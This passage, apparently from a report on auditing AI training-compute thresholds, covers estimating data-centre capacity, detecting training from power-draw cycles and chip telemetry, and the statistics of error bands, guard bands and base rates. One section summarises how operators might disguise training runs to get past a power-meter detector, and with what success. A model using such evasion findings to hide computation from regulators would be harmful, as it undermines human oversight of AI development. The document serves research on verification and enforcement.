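When an auditor misjudges the capacity of a known site, an overestimate can cause a false alarm and an underestimate can cause a miss. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can be underestimated because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

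An auditor who knows a site's power can still misestimate its compute by assuming the wrong chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the capacity of 199,000 H100s with 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100 equivalents per megawatt. The Huawei site has about 480, partly because its chips are less efficient. Epoch AI expects newer chips to raise the Omaha figure to about 2,300 per megawatt by 2028. Epoch AI also reduced its estimate for the Huawei buildings to allow for empty space, because only about 76% of the computer racks in the surrounding district were reportedly in use. If the Huawei buildings are full, their capacity is about a third higher than estimated.

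An auditor who misjudges how a site is used can also make both errors. Assuming that all the chips trained one model, when most were answering users' questions, may make a compliant company look like a violator, while the reverse mistake may hide a violation. Ownership records do little to prevent this. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and they rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer that uses them, according to its *FAQ*. Even for Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively.

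OpenAI has disclosed more about its capacity than most developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about 50 times the American threshold. OpenAI could therefore have trained a model above the threshold, but the calculation provides almost no evidence about whether a particular model was above it. The same calculation can be conclusive for a small company. A company with 500 H100s and no rented capacity could not reach even the European threshold in a year at 50% utilisation.

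## Telling training apart from other work on the same chips

A regulator that knows a site's capacity still has to find out what the chips were doing. Chips that train models can also run finished models for users (inference). Meta can use its cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for either, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026).

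An auditor who doubts the company's records needs some physical sign of training. Total electricity use is a weak sign because the energy per operation varies too much for a meter to rule out a large amount of hidden computing, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Moment-to-moment changes in power draw are more informative.

### A cycle of about one second

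In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results so that every copy of the model receives the same update. This cycle repeats about once a second. The chips draw much more power while computing than while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing out these power swings, estimates that a run on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the power draw of training, with computing taking up 55 to 80% of each cycle.

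Serving users has no such steady cycle. Requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length, and the software changes which requests it processes together at every step. The power draw may fluctuate as much as in training, but it does so at many frequencies at once.

Utilities have seen cycles like this on the real grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a swing repeating about every 2.5 seconds. The swing came from the data centres' work, though engineers first took it for a fault in the grid's stability. At least some of the signal therefore passes through the power supplies and transformers between the chips and the grid.

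### Following the cycle with a power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a test for this cycle in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The regulator owns a meter on the site's power supply that the operator cannot tamper with. The null hypothesis is that the site is doing its declared work, mostly serving users, and the alternative is that a large training run has replaced that work. In both cases, eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share a tenth of the site's peak computing power, so the test has to find one strong cycle among several weak ones.

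Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested cable can change how long steps take. These changes can last anywhere from seconds to hours. They spread the peak produced by the repeating steps across a range of frequencies, so a simple test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency misses it.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. It divides a five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how far each of 23 frequencies, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, stands out from the typical level. It then searches for the path through the frames that collects the most contrast without jumping around:

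V = (total contrast along the path − total number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is measured on a logarithmic scale, and each move to the next frequency subtracts one point. A real training cycle drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with few moves and score highly. Inference fluctuates randomly, so a path must either jump often or pass through points of low contrast, and both lower its score. The regulator sets the cut-off at the score that only 1% of records without training exceed, which was about 0.91 in these simulations. Kimpson and colleagues show an example of such a record, which scored 0.73.

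At that cut-off, the tracker detected every simulated training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% at the largest drift tested. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at a moderate drift. The tracker also detected every run when the large run used only a fifth of the site's AI power. That makes it useful at shared sites, although it does not measure the large run's share.

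The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over one second, the high and low halves of a typical cycle cancelled out and detection fell to 32%.

### Three false alarms a day at an innocent site

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window produces an average of 288 × 0.01 = 2.88 false alarms a day at an innocent site, or about 260 over a 90-day audit. If the windows are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.99^288, or about 6%. A regulator that accused a company after a single alarm would then accuse about 94% of innocent companies on the first day.

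The 1% figure is uncertain because Kimpson and colleagues set the cut-off for most of their results from only 200 innocent records, allowing two to exceed it. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, which would mean between one and ten false alarms a day.

To reach a verdict, the regulator therefore needs a rule for the whole day or the whole run. The simplest is to count alarms. If the false-alarm rate really is 1% and the windows are independent, an innocent site has ten or more alarms on fewer than one day in 1,000, so the regulator could flag any site that reaches ten in a day. A training run that the tracker detects in 8% of windows would produce about 23 alarms a day and almost certainly be caught. A run that it detects in only 2% of windows would produce about six a day and reach ten on roughly 7% of days.

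Kimpson and colleagues found that a different rule caught more runs. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 innocent windows and calculate p, roughly the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high. The window then receives a weight:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The regulator multiplies the weights as the day goes on and flags the site if the product passes 1,000. An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, has a weight of 0.7, which reduces the product. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and one that ranks above all 5,000 innocent windows multiplies it by 35, so two of those at the start of the day would be enough to flag the site. If the windows are independent, this rule keeps the chance of flagging an innocent site below 0.1%, however long the regulator watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, it raised three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with that limit.

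### Operators who try to conceal training

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator who knows how the detector works might disguise a run. In 43 of the 46 settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the runs. The most effective disguise they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows.

Watching for a day recovers much of that loss. Of 200 simulated runs using this disguise, the day-long rule flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within 24 hours, at the false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The type-II error rate after a day was therefore 13%. For nearly all the missed runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the same rule would not have caught them in a month either.

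Concealment also makes training less efficient. In a small experiment, a model trained with the most effective disguise needed 93% more compute to match one trained normally, or 81% more after careful tuning. If the 93% figure held for large models, a company hiding a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. But the experimental model had only 30 million parameters, and a company might find an untested disguise that needs less extra compute.

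### Simulated data and innocent cycles

All the power records in the study are simulated, because companies keep measurements from large AI sites private. The training simulation has some support, since Ko and Zhu based their model on published measurements. The inference simulation has less, since Kimpson and colleagues wrote that model themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The false-alarm rate depends mainly on the inference simulation, so it is the less trustworthy of the two error rates.

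The detector also responds to any steady cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a non-AI calculation that repeats about once a second, a power controller in the hardware, and user requests that arrive in regular waves. They tried three more elaborate classifiers, and each mislabelled every load as training at least 97% of the time.

This kind of error gets worse with repetition. The day-long rule protects a site that isn't training a model from occasional high scores that occur by chance. But a site with a permanent harmless cycle would score highly in window after window, and the rule could flag it within ten minutes. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a list of each site's known harmless cycles. This would first require access to study the hardware. Even with such a list, an alarm would not prove that the site had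 trained a model.

Power smoothing can cause the opposite error. Rapid swings in power draw can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so utilities have begun to restrict them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, allows swings of no more than 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, a range that includes every frequency the tracker searches. Ardestani and colleagues report that software at Meta removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw while reducing performance by less than 3%. An operator might install similar software only to protect the grid and still leave an outside meter with little to detect. Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing but not a completely flat load. If the load were completely flat, the regulator would have to move its meter closer to the chips.

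### Measurements at the chip

The signal is clearer closer to the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training or running 17 open language models, or doing one of 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models that were not in its training data.

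*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect training without a probe, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Across about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. But these readings pass through software that the operator controls. The result holds only if the hardware prevents the operator from falsifying them, and that protection still has to be built.

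Both classifiers did worse on training that the researchers had deliberately disguised in a way the classifier had not seen before:

| Measurement | Ordinary work | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the whole site (simulated) | 96–100% of training detected, 1% false alarms per five-minute window | 27% of windows detected, 87% of runs within a day |
| Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
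| Readings from the chip itself | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |

The low figures in the last row are close to a worst case, because the disguises came from someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. After Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A regulator cannot count on having such examples, so the results for unfamiliar disguises are the better guide. Each study used a single machine with at most eight chips.

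*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of disguised training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the regulator records the chip doing it, and a monitor then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, about 2.7 a day per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. The estimate is very rough, because it comes from a single alarm and almost all of the 8.8 hours was idle time.

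An alarm from this monitor indicates that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip was doing undeclared non-AI work. It can also miss training without any sign of trouble if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or falsified, so Kimpson recommends that regulators supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor on known training.

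### Why accuracy does not give either error rate

Accuracy is the share of all recordings that a classifier labels correctly. If s is the share of recordings that are training, then for a classifier that only separates training from other work:

accuracy = s × (1 − type-II error rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − type-I error rate)

Many combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates can produce the same accuracy figure, and the figure changes with the mix of recordings. At a site where 1% of time windows contain training, a program that labeled every window "not training" would be 99% accurate and miss every training run.

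Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy means about 28 mistakes in 930 recordings. Of these recordings, 510 were training and 170 were inference, so always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. A regulator would use the classifier very differently depending on which recordings it got wrong. If all 28 were training recordings, it would miss 5.5% of training and never raise a false alarm. If all 28 were inference recordings labelled as training, it would catch all the training but wrongly flag 16% of the inference recordings.

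Rahman and Tajdari publish the two error rates behind their 98.2% figure. Their classifier missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, judging activity in windows that were mostly 30 seconds long. A chip that does no training has 2,880 such windows a day, which at that rate would produce about 88 false alarms. These would probably be spread unevenly, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on the same job. It might flag a few non-training programs almost constantly and most others never.

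Error rates can also change greatly when the chips do different work. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from the same type of chip. One mislabelled as training every window in which the chip was reading users' prompts, which is an ordinary part of inference. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but entirely missed one of the three hidden training runs in the test. A regulator could not have predicted either result from the 97% figure.

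### Training compute that looks like inference

Even if a classifier identified physical activity perfectly, its labels would not always match the legal definition of training compute. When a model attempts problems during reinforcement learning or generates private synthetic data, the chips are running inference, but the European Commission counts that work as training compute. None of these studies lists reinforcement learning among the training it tested.

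A company that pre-trained a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 4 × 10^24 to generate private training data would be above the European threshold. But a classifier that labelled every hour correctly would count only 7 × 10^24 as training, and an auditor who relied on it would clear the company.

Training below the threshold is legal without notification, and a small run has the same kind of cycle as a large one, so a detector can correctly report training at a site where nobody has broken any rule. The auditor still has to apply the hardware formula to decide whether the run exceeded the threshold. A continuous power record could help estimate the running time, because it would show roughly when the cycle started and stopped.

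## Turning an uncertain estimate into a verdict

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the regulator's own estimate is 1.4 × 10^25. The estimate is above the European threshold of 10^25, but many runs well below the threshold also get estimates above it. Whether the regulator should flag the developer depends on how large its estimation errors usually are and how often developers break the rule. It also depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to accuse an innocent company, which the regulator cannot determine by measuring compute more accurately.

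### A model of the error

Because errors in a compute estimate multiply, the model uses logarithms:

log E = log C + e

C is the run's true training compute and E is the regulator's estimate. The error, e, is the base-10 logarithm of E/C, so an error of 1 means that the estimate is ten times too high. In this model, e follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation s. A larger s means a less accurate method.

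The regulator flags the run if E is above a cut-off, X. The chance of this is:

P(flag) = Φ((log C − log X) ÷ s)

The expression in brackets is how far the true compute is above the cut-off, in standard deviations. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns that distance into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

The formula applies to runs that the regulator knows about and that the developer has not declared to be above the threshold. If such a run really is above the threshold, it is a violation, and P(flag) is the detection probability. Otherwise P(flag) is the chance of a false alarm.

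The standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, s, can be calculated from an error band. A normal distribution has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so a 90% band of a factor k gives s = log k ÷ 1.645. For a factor of 3, s is 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29. A run estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 0.301 above a cut-off of 10^25 on the logarithmic scale, or 1.04 standard deviations, so the probability that it exceeded the cut-off is Φ(1.04), or 85%.

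The table shows results for four error bands when the cut-off is at the threshold. The 30% band is the accuracy that the European Commission expects of providers, treated here as a factor of 1.3. The other three are Epoch AI's confidence classes.

| 90% error band | s | Run at half the threshold: flagged | Run at twice the threshold: caught | Run at ten times the threshold: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
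| 30% | 0.07 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.29 | 15% | 85% | 100% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.61 | 31% | 69% | 95% |
| Factor of 31 | 0.91 | 37% | 63% | 86% |

With the widest band, the regulator flags 63% of developers that used twice the threshold and 37% of those that used half the threshold. Tossing a coin would flag 50% of each group.

### Raising the cut-off

A company that uses exactly 10^25 FLOP complies with the European rule. If the cut-off is also 10^25, that company has a 50% chance of being flagged, however accurate the method is. To reduce the chance to 5%, the regulator has to move the cut-off to 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, which is k times the threshold by the definition of s. The cut-off therefore rises by exactly the width of the error band.

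| 90% error band | Cut-off (FLOP) | Twofold violation: caught | Tenfold violation: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 27% | 96% |
| Factor of 10 | 10^26 | 13% | 50% |
| Factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 9% | 29% |

This protection barely reduces the violations that an auditor with good records can catch. But an auditor working from public clues has to give up on catching twofold violations, the kind a developer could most plausibly pass off as a run below the threshold.

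Under the model, a regulator can flag a company at the threshold no more than 5% of the time and catch a violation at least 95% of the time only if the violation is at least k² times the threshold. That is 1.7 times for the 30% band, 9 times for a factor of 3, 100 times for a factor of 10 and about 960 times for a factor of 31. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the European threshold. If a company hid a run of that size, a regulator with only a speculative estimate and the 5% cut-off would miss it 41% of the time.

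Critics of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, similarly called it basically unverifiable because estimates of Soviet tests were uncertain by a factor of two, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*. If that factor was a 90% band, the critics were right only about small violations. Treating estimates above 300 kilotons as violations would have caught 95% of tests at 600 kilotons, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for a test at the 150-kiloton limit.

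In Epoch AI's tests of benchmark-based estimates, an auditor using a cut-off of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would not have flagged the two models that the estimates wrongly placed above the threshold. But in one of two tests, the auditor would also have missed Llama 3 405B, whose training compute was almost four times the threshold.

### Guard bands and the two risks

Engineers and inspectors have long faced this problem. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106:2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes. It covers any decision about whether a measured item meets a limit, from the weight shown by a grocery scale to the mercury in waste water.

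The guide calls the gap between the legal limit and the cut-off a guard band. Putting the cut-off on the lenient side of the limit gives "guarded rejection", which suits an inspector who wants clear evidence before acting against someone. If letting a bad item through is the greater worry, the cut-off can go on the strict side, which gives "guarded acceptance". With no guard band, the two parties share the risk, and an item measured very close to the limit has up to a 50% chance of a wrong verdict.

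Speeding tickets are the guide's example of guarded rejection. Suppose a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above, which is 3.09 standard deviations over the limit. The same margin in a compute audit would put the cut-off at 1.6 times the threshold for the 30% band, 8 times for a factor of 3, 76 times for a factor of 10 and about 630 times for a factor of 31. A regulator that had to be 99.9% sure could therefore do very little with public estimates alone.

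OIML calls the chance of wrongly accepting a bad item the consumer's risk, because the buyer usually bears the cost, and the chance of wrongly rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In a compute audit the public is the consumer and the developer is the producer. (The guide also calls a wrong acceptance a "false positive", the reverse of the usage here.)

These risks differ from the two error rates because the guide calculates both risks as shares of all the items inspected. In one of its examples, a factory makes 100 resistors, of which 10 are out of specification. Inspectors wrongly accept 1 of those 10 and wrongly reject 7 of the 90 good ones, so the consumer's risk is 1% and the producer's risk is 7%. The type-II error rate is 1 in 10, or 10%, and the type-I error rate is 7 in 90, or about 8%. A regulator that reported a "1% risk of missing a violation" in the guide's sense could be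 missing a tenth of all violations if 10% of runs were violations, or all of them if only 1% were.

### Where the model is too kind to the auditor

The model assumes that the errors are unbiased, meaning that they average zero on the logarithmic scale. OIML assumes the same, since its method starts after the inspector has corrected for every known systematic effect. If a bias remains, the verdict can be wrong, as Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued had happened under the test-ban treaty. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, they argued that American analysts had overestimated Soviet tests by not properly allowing for geological differences between the two countries' test sites, which led to false claims that the Soviet Union had broken the limit.

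Estimates of compute from benchmark scores have a similar problem, because they are too high for efficiently trained models. If an estimate is typically three times too high, with a band of a factor of 3 around that, a run at half the threshold is flagged 73% of the time instead of the 15% expected without the bias. Repeating the estimate would not help, because each repeat would have the same bias.

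The model also assumes that errors are normally distributed, but real errors include blunders. With a band of a factor of 3, audits should overestimate compute by a factor of 18 or more less than once in 100,000 times. But an auditor who counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, instead of only the active ones, would make an error that large. The figures for very low false-alarm rates, such as those for the 99.9% standard above, are therefore the least reliable.

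Epoch AI's error bands describe where the true value probably lies, given the estimate. The last assumption is that they also describe how far estimates scatter around a given true value, which is the quantity used in the model. The two are the same only if the auditor had almost no idea of the run's size beforehand. Epoch AI usually has some idea, for example from the size of the company, and its bands may already include that knowledge.

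OIML gives a formula for combining earlier knowledge with a new measurement, which can be rearranged to estimate how much wider the error band would be without the earlier knowledge. If Epoch AI knew a run's compute to within a factor of 31 before looking at any details and a factor of 10 afterwards, the details alone would have given an error band of a factor of about 22. If the final band were a factor of 3, the details alone would have given only 3.2. The tables are therefore probably about right for confident estimates and too optimistic for weaker ones.

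### Why most flags can be wrong

The chance that a flagged developer is guilty depends on both the error rates and the base rate, which is the share of audited runs that are violations. Even exact error rates are therefore not enough to calculate that chance.

Suppose an auditor checks 400 training runs, of which 20 (5%) are violations. Each violating run used twice the threshold, and each compliant run used half of it. The auditor's estimates have an error band of a factor of 3, and the auditor flags every run whose estimate is above the threshold. This flags 85% of the 20 violations, which is 17, and 15% of the 380 compliant runs, which is 57. Only 17 of the 74 flags, or 23%, are correct. Raising the cut-off to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would make about 80% of the flags correct, but the auditor would then catch only 5 of the 20 violations.

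This result is easy to get wrong, and even OIML's guide gets it wrong in an example about ball bearings. In the example, 4.2% of the bearings are faulty, the consumer's risk is 0.1% and the producer's risk is about 7.5%. The guide says that 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection are good, but it defines the producer's risk as a share of all bearings. Inspectors correctly reject about 4.1% of all bearings and wrongly reject about 7.5%, so about 65% of the bearings that fail are good.

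Even with a fixed limit on false alarms, the rarer violations are, the larger the share of an audit's flags that are wrong. Consider an audit that catches every violation but also flags 5% of compliant runs. If 5% of all runs are violations, 49% of its flags are wrong. If only 1% are violations, 83% are wrong.

### Models near the threshold

In the example, every compliant run was at half the threshold, but the risk of a false alarm rises steeply as a run's size approaches the threshold. With a factor-of-3 band and the cut-off at the threshold, the auditor flags a run at 90% of the threshold 44% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a run at a fifth of the threshold and 0.03% for one at a tenth. Almost all false alarms therefore come from runs just below the threshold, so their number depends on how many such runs there are.

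Many known models are close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above that level gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Fourteen of the estimates are no higher than 3 × 10^25, and six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. An auditor whose estimates could be off by a factor of 3 could not confidently place any of the 14 above the threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from April 2025, suggests that measurement error will matter no less as models grow. Its median forecast is that the number of models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP will grow from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 from 7 to 81. The number between the two levels would therefore grow from 38 to 84, or by about 15 a year. These borderline cases would fall from 84% to 51% of all models above the threshold, but the number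 of new ones would stay about the same each year.

The forecast also implies roughly equal numbers of models in each tenfold range of training compute, because each range gets about ten times as much total compute as the one below it. That suggests about another 15 new models a year between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and all comply, an auditor whose estimates have a band of a factor of 3 and who sets the cut-off at the threshold would wrongly flag about 12% of them, or one or two developers a year. With a band of a factor of 31, the auditor would wrongly flag 30%, or four or five a year.

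The true numbers are probably higher than forecast, because the forecast uses a database of notable models, and a model far smaller than the leading ones is less likely to be notable. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, of which only 156 met its criteria for notability. As the leading models move further beyond 10^25, the database will miss more of the models near that threshold.

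The law may also lead developers to train models just below the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that regulation could make it less attractive to release models that are subject to the rules. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might reasonably stop at 9.5 × 10^24 instead. That is legal, but an auditor is most likely to misjudge an honest company when its compute is this close to the threshold.

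In the United States, the leading developers are now passing the 10^26 threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 24 models above it by the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 12 to 38, and 47 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's median forecast is higher, at 80 by 2028.

Tying the threshold to the largest existing run would not help the auditor much. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, the same forecast implies that about 15 new models a year would be within a factor of about 3 of the threshold, above or below, which is about as many as for the fixed European threshold.

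### What job discrimination audits can teach

In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) studied when an official should investigate an employer for illegal discrimination, which is a very similar decision. Researchers had sent employers fictitious job applications, some with distinctively white names and some with distinctively Black names, and recorded which applicants the employers called back. An employer that calls back only the white applicants may be discriminating or may have picked them by chance.

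In one experiment, each employer received applications from two white and two Black applicants. If an employer calls back two of the four without regard to race, the chance that both are white is 1 in 6. Calling back only the two white applicants would therefore normally be weak evidence of discrimination. But Kline and Walters could also use the results from all the employers together. They estimated that at most 56% of the employers that called back exactly two applicants chose without regard to race, and 34% of these employers called back only the two white applicants. The chance that an employer that called back only the two white applicants had ignored race was therefore at most (1/6 × 0.56) ÷ 0.34, or 27%.

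They then gave each mistake a cost. Let κ be the cost of investigating an innocent employer and γ the cost of missing a guilty one. The official minimises the expected cost by investigating whenever:

probability of guilt > κ ÷ (κ + γ)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the official should investigate when the probability of guilt is above 50%. If a false accusation is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and on average no more than 20% of the investigated employers will be innocent. Fixing a test's false-alarm rate does not guarantee such a limit.

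The same rule gives a cut-off for a compute audit. In the example with 400 runs, the odds that a developer is a violator are, by Bayes' theorem, (1/19) × (E/T)^3.1, where E is the estimate and T is the threshold. The 1/19 is the base rate expressed as odds, and the exponent comes from the error band and the assumed sizes of the runs. For the estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of this section, the probability of a violation is 13%. For an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what a typical violator would produce, it is 31%.

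| Relative cost of the mistakes | Probability of guilt needed | Cut-off (FLOP) | Violators caught (of 20) | Compliant developers flagged (of 380) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 19 times as bad | 5% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 17 | 57 | 23% |
| A miss is 10 times as bad | 9% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 15 | 34 | 31% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 7 | 3 | 72% |
| A false alarm is 4 times as bad | 80% | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 90% |

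In this example, putting the cut-off at the legal threshold makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator that believes this should state that judgment openly.

Kline and Walters could estimate the base rate from thousands of job advertisements, whereas a compute regulator has only a few dozen large models and hardly any confirmed violations. Even with their data, the answer depended on the method. For employers in a larger experiment that called back only the two white applicants, the estimated probability of discrimination was at least 85% in one analysis and 62% in another.

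### The case for a low cut-off and for a high one

The best argument for a low cut-off is that the EU's AI Office can respond to a flag by asking for records, without accusing anyone. Answering takes an honest developer some time and may settle the matter. OIML describes a similar arrangement for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37, the level at which it is 95% sure that the sample exceeds the limit. A suspect result leads to a second test before anyone draws a conclusion.

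Uncertainty about the base rate may also favour a low cut-off. Kline and Walters considered a cautious official who does not know how common discrimination is and wants to limit the expected loss in the worst case. This official investigates more employers than one who relies on a single estimate, because the worst case is a large number of undetected offenders. In a compute audit, the corresponding worst case is that many companies are slightly over the threshold and none has taken on the duties that come with it.

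The argument for a high cut-off is strongest when a flag has serious consequences. A flag with a 23% chance of being right is far from proving an infringement. Wrong flags also waste staff time. In the 400-run example, the auditor would investigate 57 innocent developers to catch 17 violators. If most flags were wrong, developers and courts would also have good reason to discount later ones.

A high cut-off may also direct attention to the violations that matter most. The *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, written to help American officials interpret estimates of Soviet tests, takes into account how significant a possible violation would be as well as how uncertain the data were. With a factor-of-3 band, a cut-off of 3 × 10^25 FLOP misses most twofold violations but catches 96% of tenfold ones. That is a reasonable trade if a model at twice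 the threshold is only slightly more dangerous than one just below it, but a poor one if the regulator wants to enforce the threshold itself.

The two arguments mostly concern different decisions, so a regulator can accept both. It could request records whenever an estimate is near or above the threshold, and make a formal accusation only when the estimate exceeds the threshold by a guard band based on the estimate's accuracy. With public clues alone, the cut-off for an accusation would be so high that the regulator could rarely make one. With records accurate to 30%, the cut-off would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator would miss hardly any training runs that used twice the threshold.

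## Combining evidence and repeating audits

A regulator that relies on one estimate with a threefold error band, and limits false alarms at the threshold to 5%, catches only 27% of violations at twice the threshold. It could look for a second estimate, ask for records or audit more often. How much each helps depends mostly on whether the new evidence can be wrong for the same reason as the old.

### Averaging estimates

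Errors in compute estimates multiply, so an auditor should combine estimates by averaging their logarithms. With two estimates, this gives the square root of their product. For example, estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP combine to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If both estimates have an error band of a factor k, the band for their average is:

ln k_avg = ln k × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Here r is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The table starts from a threefold band and keeps the 5% limit on false alarms at the threshold.

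| Evidence | Error band | Twofold violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | Factor of 3 | 27% |
| Two estimates, correlation 0.5 | Factor of 2.6 | 33% |
| Two independent estimates | Factor of 2.2 | 43% |
| Four independent estimates | Factor of 1.7 | 67% |

Adding more correlated estimates soon does little to narrow the band. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would narrow the band only to 2.2, the same as two independent estimates would.

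Including a poor estimate can make the combined estimate less accurate. If an auditor gives equal weight to an estimate with a threefold band and one with a tenfold band, the average has a 3.6-fold band, so the auditor would do better to use the first estimate alone. The best weights are proportional to 1 ÷ (ln k)², where k is the size of each estimate's band (3 and 10 here). They give the better estimate 81% of the weight and narrow the band to 2.7-fold.

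Averaging can also hide a problem. Two independent estimates with threefold bands should differ by more than a factor of 4.7 only 10% of the time, and by more than a factor of 10 less than 2% of the time. An auditor who finds a tenfold gap should look for a blunder or a false record before averaging the two estimates.

### Errors that estimates share

Suppose an auditor estimates a run's compute from a site's electricity supply and again from a cloud company's bill. The sources are separate, but each gives only chip-hours, which the auditor has to multiply by a guess at utilisation. If the guess is 35% and the chips achieved 50%, both estimates are 30% too low.

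For two equally accurate estimates, the correlation between their errors is the share of the error variance they have in common. If utilisation is known only to be between 20 and 60%, its error band is a factor of 1.73. When each estimate has a total band of a factor of 3, utilisation accounts for a quarter of the variance, so the correlation is 0.25. If better images and bills narrow each band to a factor of 2, the correlation rises to 0.63, because utilisation is now most of the remaining error. The average of the two estimates then has a band of about 1.9, compared with 1.6 if they were independent. More chip counts could not narrow the average's band below 1.73.

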